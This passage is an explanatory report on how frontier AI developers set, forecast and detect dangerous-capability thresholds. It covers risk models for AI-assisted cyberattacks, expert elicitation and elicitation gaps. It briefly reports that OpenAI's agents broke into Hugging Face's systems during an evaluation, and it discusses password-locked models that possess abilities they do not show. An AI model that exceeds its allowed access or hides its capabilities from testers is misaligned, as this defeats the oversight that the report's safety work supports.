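# Anticipating dangerous-capability thresholds in frontier AI models: risk modelling, forecasting and early warning

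## What is a dangerous-capability threshold, and why must its crossing be foreseen?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. In 2026, the term covers the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few competitors. Many of their abilities can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps intruders as much as it helps the engineers who repair them. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause or enable severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

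A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering for misuse, monitoring use, limiting who gets access, and securing the weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with a copy and enough hardware run the model). To find out how a model's abilities compare with the thresholds, testers run evaluations, which range from automated sets of tasks to laboratory studies. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking its thresholds to its safeguards.

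By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. Most of them cover the same risks: a model could help someone build a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or automate AI research and so speed up the development of other capabilities.

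The idea is only a few years old. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide decisions about training and release. The same year, METR proposed that companies adopt policies based on such tests, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more have since made the same commitment.

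### If a model can do this, then the developer does that

In a threshold commitment, a developer promises that if its model can do X, it will put safeguards Y in place before taking step Z. Step Z is usually public release, but it can also be internal use or further training. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, provided that it had put the matching safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. The first condition depends on a forecast, because nobody can judge what distance is sufficient without some idea of how fast models improve.

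OpenAI uses two levels. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it deploys the model. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route, and OpenAI then needs safeguards while the model is still in development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first assigned this level to a model in September 2026.

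Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

Anthropic's thresholds include one for the production of novel chemical or biological weapons and one for the automation of AI research. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the second means a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities as a whole advance, compared with 2018 to 2024. A doubling of researchers' productivity would not count. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This finding alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's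 models have crossed the threshold, because it compares one company's development speed with the previous year's, not the overall pace of AI progress with that of 2018 to 2024.

Developers also keep revising their threshold definitions. Anthropic revised its weapons threshold in May 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for AI research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework that same month. Anyone who forecasts a crossing therefore has to cite a specific, dated version of the definition, because the forecast may come true under one version but not the next.

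The "then" half varies in strength. In its 2025 text, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the company to pause but does not generally require it to, and the February 2026 version presents one table of thresholds as a recommendation to the whole industry.

### Why capability, and not risk or computing power

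A developer could set its limits on something other than a model's capabilities. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options.

The simplest measure for setting a threshold is compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can foresee crossing a compute threshold almost perfectly. But the crossing is a poor indicator of what the model can do. More compute has gone with more ability so far, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less. Researchers try to correct for this by using effective compute, which adjusts training compute for algorithmic progress. Even so, a compute threshold misses small dangerous models and makes evaluators spend time on large harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum would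 use it as a first filter at most.

A threshold can also be set on risk itself, stated as a probability and an amount of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have long records and know how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for frontier AI, and a model may cause harm in a way nobody has seen before. Society would also have to agree on how much risk to accept, which is a question of values that measurement cannot settle.

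Capability lies between the two. Testers can already examine whether a model can give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen, and that ability is much more closely linked to harm than compute is. But a capability threshold leaves out the context in which the model is used. The same ability does more damage if anyone can use the model anonymously than if only a hundred vetted laboratories can. The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which Meta has adopted. The developer starts with outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios that lead to them, and asks whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This approach takes some of the missing context into account but requires much more judgement.

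OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of November 2026, proposes instead that developers agree on shared thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Like compute, perplexity is a general measure, so two models with the same score may differ in the laboratory knowledge or hacking skill that a framework covers.

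### Prediction, warning, detection

Before a company trains a new model, it has nothing to test, so it can only predict whether the model will cross a threshold, based on earlier models and the resources it plans to spend. During training, it can test intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and may get a warning that the model is close to the threshold but has not reached it. Once the model is complete, the company can detect a crossing that has already happened.

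People often use "evaluation" for all of this, which hides how different the evidence is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, distinguish between models that exist and models that do not yet exist. Testers can interact with existing models, but they have to infer the abilities of future models indirectly, which requires extra assumptions.

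A warning also depends on such assumptions. Developers usually look for precursors, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. They build an early-warning test around these and set an alert threshold, the score at which they must act. The distance between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is the safety margin. For this to work, the precursor must exist, be measurable and appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be so small that a model crosses it between scheduled tests. The two may also arrive together, for example because a single improvement in training produces both, in which case more frequent testing would not help. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer in its first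 policy, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

Detection is the easiest of the three tasks, but it is still hard. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates a possible crossing. If the result leaves doubt, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can ask for deeper studies before it makes a judgement on all the evidence. Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. So a company may not detect a crossing until the model is already in service and somebody finds a better way to use it.

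OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement shows why the choice of indicator matters. A model meets the definition if it is a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI labels a leading indicator. A model also meets it by bringing about a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A company that waited for this second, lagging indicator would confirm that the threshold had been crossed only after months of dangerous acceleration.

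### Why detection alone comes too late

Lead time is the time between a warning and the crossing of the threshold. If safeguards take six months to build and the warning comes eight months ahead, the company has two months to spare. If the warning comes only two months ahead, the company faces a four-month gap in which it must either pause the model or run it without adequate protection. If the company can only detect a crossing that has already happened, the lead time is zero at best and the gap is at least the full six months.

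That period is long. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans for the safeguards its next level would require: four layers of protection against misuse and some twenty kinds of security control, from hardware procurement to fake weights to bait thieves. Its teams were building these safeguards before it had declared that any model needed them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a more recent case. On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. It met the goal on 6 October, which was ahead of schedule but still took seven and a half months. The goal was a single item, and Anthropic had called it a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict.

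A company can guard against misuse by outsiders by withholding a model until the safeguards are ready. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical about evaluations in general, accept that thorough tests before release could catch a sudden dangerous ability in time. But this works only if the model stays withheld, and there are two ways that can fail.

The risk of theft is one reason the crossing must be foreseen. Filters, monitoring and access limits run on the company's servers, so a thief who copies a model's weights escapes them. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could steal frontier weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, in part to protect its weights better. A stolen model cannot be recalled, so security has to be in place by the time the dangerous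 weights exist.

The other is the company's own use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lays out three stages: research in closed test environments, then practical work by employees, then release, with a safety review before each new stage. Harm can occur even in the first stage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on closed environments alone to contain highly capable models. If the danger is that a model acts against its developers' intentions, testing it after training means running a model that may be unsafe.

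OpenAI partly accepts this point in its framework. It commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has, and it also applies its rules on Critical models to models it forecasts will become Critical.

### A late warning and a false alarm

A developer that acts on forecasts may get a warning too late, or never, and the model then crosses the threshold before the safeguards are finished. The developer may also prepare for a crossing that does not happen.

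The first error can lead to the harm the threshold exists to prevent. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy once it began, which leaves little room to learn from the first mistake.

False alarms waste money and time and can set a company back against its competitors. Recent precautions by AI companies indicate how large these losses could be, though nobody has shown that any of the precautions was unnecessary. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin, and the company says its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American firms are often only a few months apart. False alarms also affect users, when a filter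 blocks a biologist or security engineer doing legitimate work. And a company that has raised several false alarms will probably find it harder to get its own staff to act on the next one.

Comparing the two errors is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a model crosses the threshold before safeguards could otherwise be ready, *L* the loss if it crosses without them, and *F* the cost of preparing for nothing. If preparation fully averts the loss, it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *L*). If the loss were twenty times the cost of a false alarm, a company should start preparing at a probability of just under 5%, long before it believes a crossing is likely. The formula does not account for who bears *F* and *L*. The developer bears most of *F*, immediately and with certainty, while *L* falls largely on other people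 and may never occur. A company that weighs only its own costs will therefore wait for more evidence than the public would want. OpenAI gives a version of this argument as its reason for wanting shared standards, saying that without them more careful developers fall behind.

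## How does a risk model turn a feared harm into a capability threshold?

A company that sets its cyber threshold at the ability to automate a whole attack implies that the danger becomes intolerable at about that point. A risk model is the reasoning behind such a claim, a step-by-step explanation of how an AI model's ability could lead to harm, with a probability for each step where anyone can estimate one.

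*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to derive a capability threshold from a feared harm. A company or regulator first states how much risk it will accept, as a likelihood and an amount of harm. It then maps the routes by which an AI model could cause that harm and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk passes the accepted limit. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures to require of power plants.

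### From a harm to a formula

A risk model starts with a harm, but people disagree about how large that harm must be. In an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He takes these figures from some frontier AI laws. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack could meet Casper's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's.

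The tolerated likelihood is even harder to choose. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill a thousand people, Koessler and colleagues report limits from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country. These limits differ by a factor of a hundred thousand, so an AI company can find a precedent for almost any number it chooses. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within twelve months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

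The analyst next names who would cause the harm, to whom and by what method, then breaks the route to that harm into stages. Smaller stages are easier to match with a test of the AI model, and they show where an attacker usually gets stuck. But each further division forces the analyst to pick particular methods and leave out others. An expert estimating the chance that a state breaks into a network can draw on everything she knows about such operations, but she can't use all of that knowledge if she has to estimate five sub-steps of one specific break-in.

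The analyst then estimates the risk twice, without the AI model and with it, using the same formula:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

If an attack needs several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

### A worked example with invented numbers

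Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year. A group gets into the network in 30% of its attempts. Once inside, it gets its malware to run undetected 25% of the time, and if that works, it has a 40% chance of taking enough data to extort money. The overall chance of success is 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 3%. If each success does $1 million of damage, the 1,000 attempts a year cause an expected $30 million of harm.

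Now the groups get an AI model that helps them write malware, and their chance of success at that stage rises from 25% to 50%. With nothing else changed, the overall chance of success doubles to 6% and the expected harm doubles to $60 million. If the model also makes the crime easy enough to attract 50 more groups, the expected harm rises to $90 million.

The lower a stage's initial success rate, the more improving it can increase the expected harm. Malware that always worked would at most quadruple the harm, by raising that stage's success rate from 25% to 100%. If the rate had started at 90%, the harm would rise by at most 11%.

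To derive a threshold, suppose a regulator tolerates an extra $20 million of harm a year, for a total of $50 million. With the other numbers fixed, expected harm is $120 million multiplied by the chance at the malware stage, so that chance can rise to about 42% before expected harm exceeds the limit. Suppose also that experts estimate this chance at 35% with a model that can solve programming problems that take a skilled team one hour, 40% with a model that can solve two-hour problems, and 50% with one that can solve four-hour problems. A straight line between the last two estimates puts the capability threshold at problems that take about two hours and twenty minutes, and a developer can test whether a model solves problems of that length.

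But if the model also attracts the 50 extra groups, the malware stage can rise to only 28%, and even the one-hour model exceeds that limit. So the right threshold for malware skill depends partly on how many criminals the model would attract, which no test of its programming ability measures.

### Asking experts about one stage

Nobody has records of how often criminals succeed with an AI model of a given ability, so experts have to estimate it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of this approach led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to one of America's largest listed companies, installs malware, gains administrator privileges, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario was divided into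 six components: the number of groups, the attempts per year, three stages of the attack and the damage. The pilot covered only the malware stage, where professional forecasters had put the chance of success without an AI model at 25%.

To describe an AI model's ability, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked the experts to estimate the criminals' chance of producing working malware with help from an AI model that could reliably solve that puzzle but no harder ones.

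The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method for collecting expert judgements in rounds. Participants had fifteen minutes per puzzle to estimate alone, discuss one another's answers and revise their own. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The organisers don't push for agreement, and they average the final estimates. One participant lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

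The experts estimated that the AI models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If everything else in the formula stayed the same, the increase from 25% to that higher range would multiply expected harm by 1.6 to 2.6.

The range is wide mainly because the participants worked in two groups that reached different views. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that can solve hard puzzles. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than any puzzle, with many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use such a model well. On the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest human team about four hours, group A's members settled on 55% to 60% and group B's on 33%. These estimates come from only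 five people, because Murray and colleagues removed the answers of two participants who had misread the question.

A disagreement like this can move a threshold far. The malware stage in the invented example also started at 25% and could rise to 42%. A model that solves the fourth puzzle is well past that limit by group A's estimates but still some way below it by group B's. Harder puzzles would not settle the disagreement, because the groups disagree about what puzzles show. Murray and colleagues instead recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do on a realistic task with and without the AI model.

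### From one stage to nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers and their collaborators published a complete method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They want to be able to say, for example, that if an AI model scores above a certain level, annual damage will exceed $1 billion with 90% confidence. They first applied the method to cyberattacks, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

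Existing lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 possible combinations. The researchers kept the realistic ones that had been common in the past and where they expected AI to make a difference. After they merged near-duplicates, nine scenarios remained. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how the best AI models of 2025 change expected annual damage, compared with a world where attackers get no real help from AI.

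| Attacker | Attack | Estimated change in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing, then redirecting invoice payments | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Rise |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| Group of about ten | Flooding a service with traffic to shut it down | Rise |
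| Group of about ten | Ransomware against a small company | Rise |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against a large company | Fall |
| Leading hacking institution | Sabotage of a regional power utility | Rise |
| Leading hacking institution | Sabotage of a major power utility | Rise |
| One of the most capable states | Espionage | Fall |

Murray and colleagues based the stages on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving through a network. They included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. The figures for the world without AI came from crime statistics and past cases, and an expert reviewed each scenario.

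They then represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Each box holds a range of possible values and their probabilities, which depend on the boxes that point to it. The starting boxes hold the hardest task that the AI model can complete on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Arrows lead from there to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. Anyone can enter a harder task, even one that no existing model can complete, and recalculate the total.

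The network also needs rules for combining techniques. If an attack requires all of them, its chance of success is the product of their individual chances. If one is enough and the attacker can try each independently, two techniques with chances *a* and *b* together give 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so chances of 30% and 20% combine to 44%. Sometimes an attacker can try only one, for example because a failed attempt would expose him, and the calculation can then count only that one.

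The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to provide estimates for the risk model, and nine agreed. They worked on a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert estimated ten uncertain quantities at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in all. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the true value lay between them. After an online discussion, the experts made all their estimates again. The researchers skipped any stage of the attack that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, since that chance could hardly increase.

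Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have been too much work, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's range and computed the annual damage. The results show how uncertain the total is and account for lopsided ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely number of groups is 100 but the range runs from 50 to 400, the mean is about 142, whereas a calculation based only on best guesses would use 100.

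### What the simulations found

The best models of 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. That hypothetical model is probably closer to the systems of late 2026, some of which Casper calls superhuman at finding vulnerabilities.

The falls in the other two scenarios are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without AI, which by itself lowers the mean.

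Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, so the simulated experts can be checked against the human ones. Their figures for the chance of success at each stage were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Across the whole scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the simulated experts were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, those results are much too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using them to compare risks and set priorities.

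None of the four factors in the formula was the main cause of the increase in risk across all scenarios. In the phishing scenario, for example, AI greatly increased the number of attacks, so a developer that tested only for advanced hacking skill would miss much of the added harm. In the attack on a major power utility, the simulated experts saw sophisticated exploits as the one bottleneck. They judged that the models of 2025 could not give meaningful help with these, but that a model that solved the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. A capability threshold is better suited to scenarios like this, where the risk jumps when a particular ability appears.

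### Soft numbers, linked stages and missing routes

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are opinions. The nine human experts' answers partly support this objection. One expert put a quantity at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring the starting figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Experts who know they disagree with their colleagues should usually give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of her range was only 0.38 on average, and as low as 0.08 for one expert, so some were probably far too confident.

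Murray and colleagues reply that nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgement where data are scarce, and that discussion and averaging reduce individual bias. They also tested a reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and figures for a world without AI, which he could judge from experience. Nobody has comparable experience of what a much more capable AI model would change.

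Their better argument is that numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly statistics stay flat, somebody has to revise it, whereas almost any outcome is consistent with a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". Numerical estimates also show where experts disagree, as the pilot did. They can therefore help improve a threshold over time, but they can't make the first one reliable, and nobody wants to wait for statistics on rare catastrophes to correct it.

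The stages are also not independent. A group skilled enough to break in is probably also good at writing malware, so multiplying its average chances at the two stages would understate the danger. The method therefore uses experts' estimates of the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before. This doesn't fully account for links between the stages and the rest of the formula. For example, more criminals will presumably try an attack that has become easier, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this.

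Another invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, 100 groups each make one attempt with a 3% chance of success, which gives 3 successes on average. In the other, AI has made the crime easier, and 300 groups each make one attempt with a 9% chance, which gives 27. The average across the two futures is 15 successes, but multiplying the average number of groups, 200, by the average chance, 6%, gives 12. The simulation avoids part of this error because each run takes all its values from one expert, and an expert who expects AI to help criminals a lot will tend to give high values throughout.

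A risk model also leaves out whatever its makers did not think of. Within a scenario, an attacker may find a way in that the diagram doesn't contain. Broad stages help because experts can allow for unlisted methods in their estimates. Whole scenarios can also be missing. Murray and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new type of self-spreading program. They mostly chose kinds of attack that have happened before, arguing that new kinds will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

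The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has since weakened that defence, because all nine scenarios assume a human attacker. Attacks that have never happened are also hard to model this way, because the calculation multiplies the number of attempts made without AI, which is zero.

Missing routes and the method's weak treatment of rare, extremely damaging attacks make the estimated risk too low. Murray and colleagues also make simplifying assumptions that push the estimate up, such as that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve their protection in response. Since nobody knows which errors are larger, a developer can't treat the total as either a safe upper limit or a minimum.

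### Should estimated risk or measured capability decide?

A company could skip the capability threshold and base its decisions directly on the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in limits on risk. Such limits concern the harm itself, and they can use the same unit for different dangers, so a company is less likely to be unintentionally strict about biological weapons and lax about cyberattacks. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

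The main argument Koessler and colleagues give against this approach is that the estimates are still too unreliable. They point to the lack of past incidents and note that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, so they suggest bringing in outside assessors or giving each stage to a different assessor. They respond to the objection that nobody has agreed how much risk to accept by noting that companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model.

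They conclude that companies should use limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. A risk estimate above the limit could still prompt further steps, such as notifying the board or running more tests.

Murray and colleagues are less satisfied with this reliance on capability thresholds, because a threshold can't show whether the safeguards it triggers are good enough. In the first invented example, the AI model added $30 million of expected harm, and the limit was $20 million. Safeguards that kept a third of the groups from using the model would cut the added harm to $20 million, and safeguards that stopped nine in ten would cut it to $3 million. A test of the model's malware skill would give the same result with either set of safeguards or with none. This is a good reason to keep using the risk model after the threshold is set, even if its numbers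 are too rough to base a release decision on.

The calculation also depends on the baseline, the level of harm expected without the AI model. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the harm a model adds in absolute terms, since the same percentage increase means many more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each company can argue that its own model adds little because criminals would get similar help elsewhere, even when the models together add a great deal. A regulator could prevent this by setting one baseline for everyone. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the tolerated level of risk.

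## How do testers find out what a model can do at its best?

A risk model can set a capability threshold at, for example, programming problems that take a skilled team two hours and twenty minutes. The developer then has to measure how close its current model is to that threshold. Every forecast of when a model will cross the threshold starts from this measurement and adds an estimate of how fast models improve, so a measurement that is too low makes the predicted date too late.

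Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. A test shows that the current model can complete two-hour tasks. That leaves three doublings, so the developer expects to reach the threshold in a year. Its safeguards take six months to build, so it decides to start on them in six months. But the testers gave the model poor tools, and a more skilled user can get it to complete eight-hour tasks. Only one doubling remains, which will take four months, so even if the developer started on the safeguards now, they would be finished two months after the threshold was reached.

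The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do when used better. The gap is hard to rule out because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses, which some reasonable prompt would bring out even if no tester has found that prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests generally cannot yet rule out a harmful capability.

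### Prompts, agent software and repeated attempts

How hard testers have to try depends on which attackers they are worried about. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), testers should approximate everything an attacker in the company's risk model could get the AI model to do. They use the model's highest settings, the best agent software available and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI is going to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of selected data.

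The easiest method is to improve the prompt. Testers can add a few solved examples or ask the model to reason step by step. Seemingly irrelevant details can also matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Agent software, often called a scaffold, lets a model run programs, look at the results and try something else. Barnett and Thiergart describe how much a new scaffold can improve a model's results. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.

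Giving a model several attempts at a task makes it more likely to succeed at least once, even when nothing else changes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success and fifty give 92%.

However, testers can't simply put a model's average score into this formula. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is again 5%, but after fifty attempts at each task it will have solved just under half of them, because more attempts don't help with tasks it can't do. To find out which case applies, testers have to repeat each task many times.

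An attacker may not be able to use all those attempts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was preparing to release, would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws on their own computers might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed in a live network probably couldn't, since each failure could give them away.

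### The gap measured in training compute

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with a gain of ten points on a hacking test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a new technique raises the score of a model trained with compute *C* from 60% to 70%. If a model without the technique would need training compute *C′* to score 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

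One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the model's original training.

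Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and several matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, though some techniques multiplied the compute needed to run the model by up to 200. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical texts was equivalent to increasing training compute about 5-fold on science and engineering tests and more than 67-fold on mathematics tests. When researchers also had the model answer many times and took the most common answer, the equivalent increase rose above 2,000-fold for mathematics but hardly changed for science and engineering.

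These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and express little confidence in any single estimate. But the low cost matters for forecasting, because it means that a model's abilities can keep growing after its developer has finished testing it. METR (2024) recommends a safety margin because the developer could improve the model before the next round of tests, and so could outsiders who have stolen the weights.

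Testers in 2026 gain less from asking a model to think step by step than they did at the time of the survey, because developers now train models to reason at length and use tools before releasing them. Barnett and Thiergart had tentatively expected future models to depend less on scaffolds. The length of time testers let a model work has become more important.

### Larger token budgets

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and a token budget limits how much a model may read and write during one attempt. Until late 2025, raising the budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how this changed. AISI and its partner Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual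 budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

Each of these runs is cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. The total cost grows because testers need many tasks, and several attempts at each, to get a reliable estimate, which an attacker who wants only one success doesn't need.

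McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI then tested whether the effect held outside hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets on five benchmarks. They let the models submit many answers and had them summarise their earlier work whenever it became too long for the context window. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the new limit.

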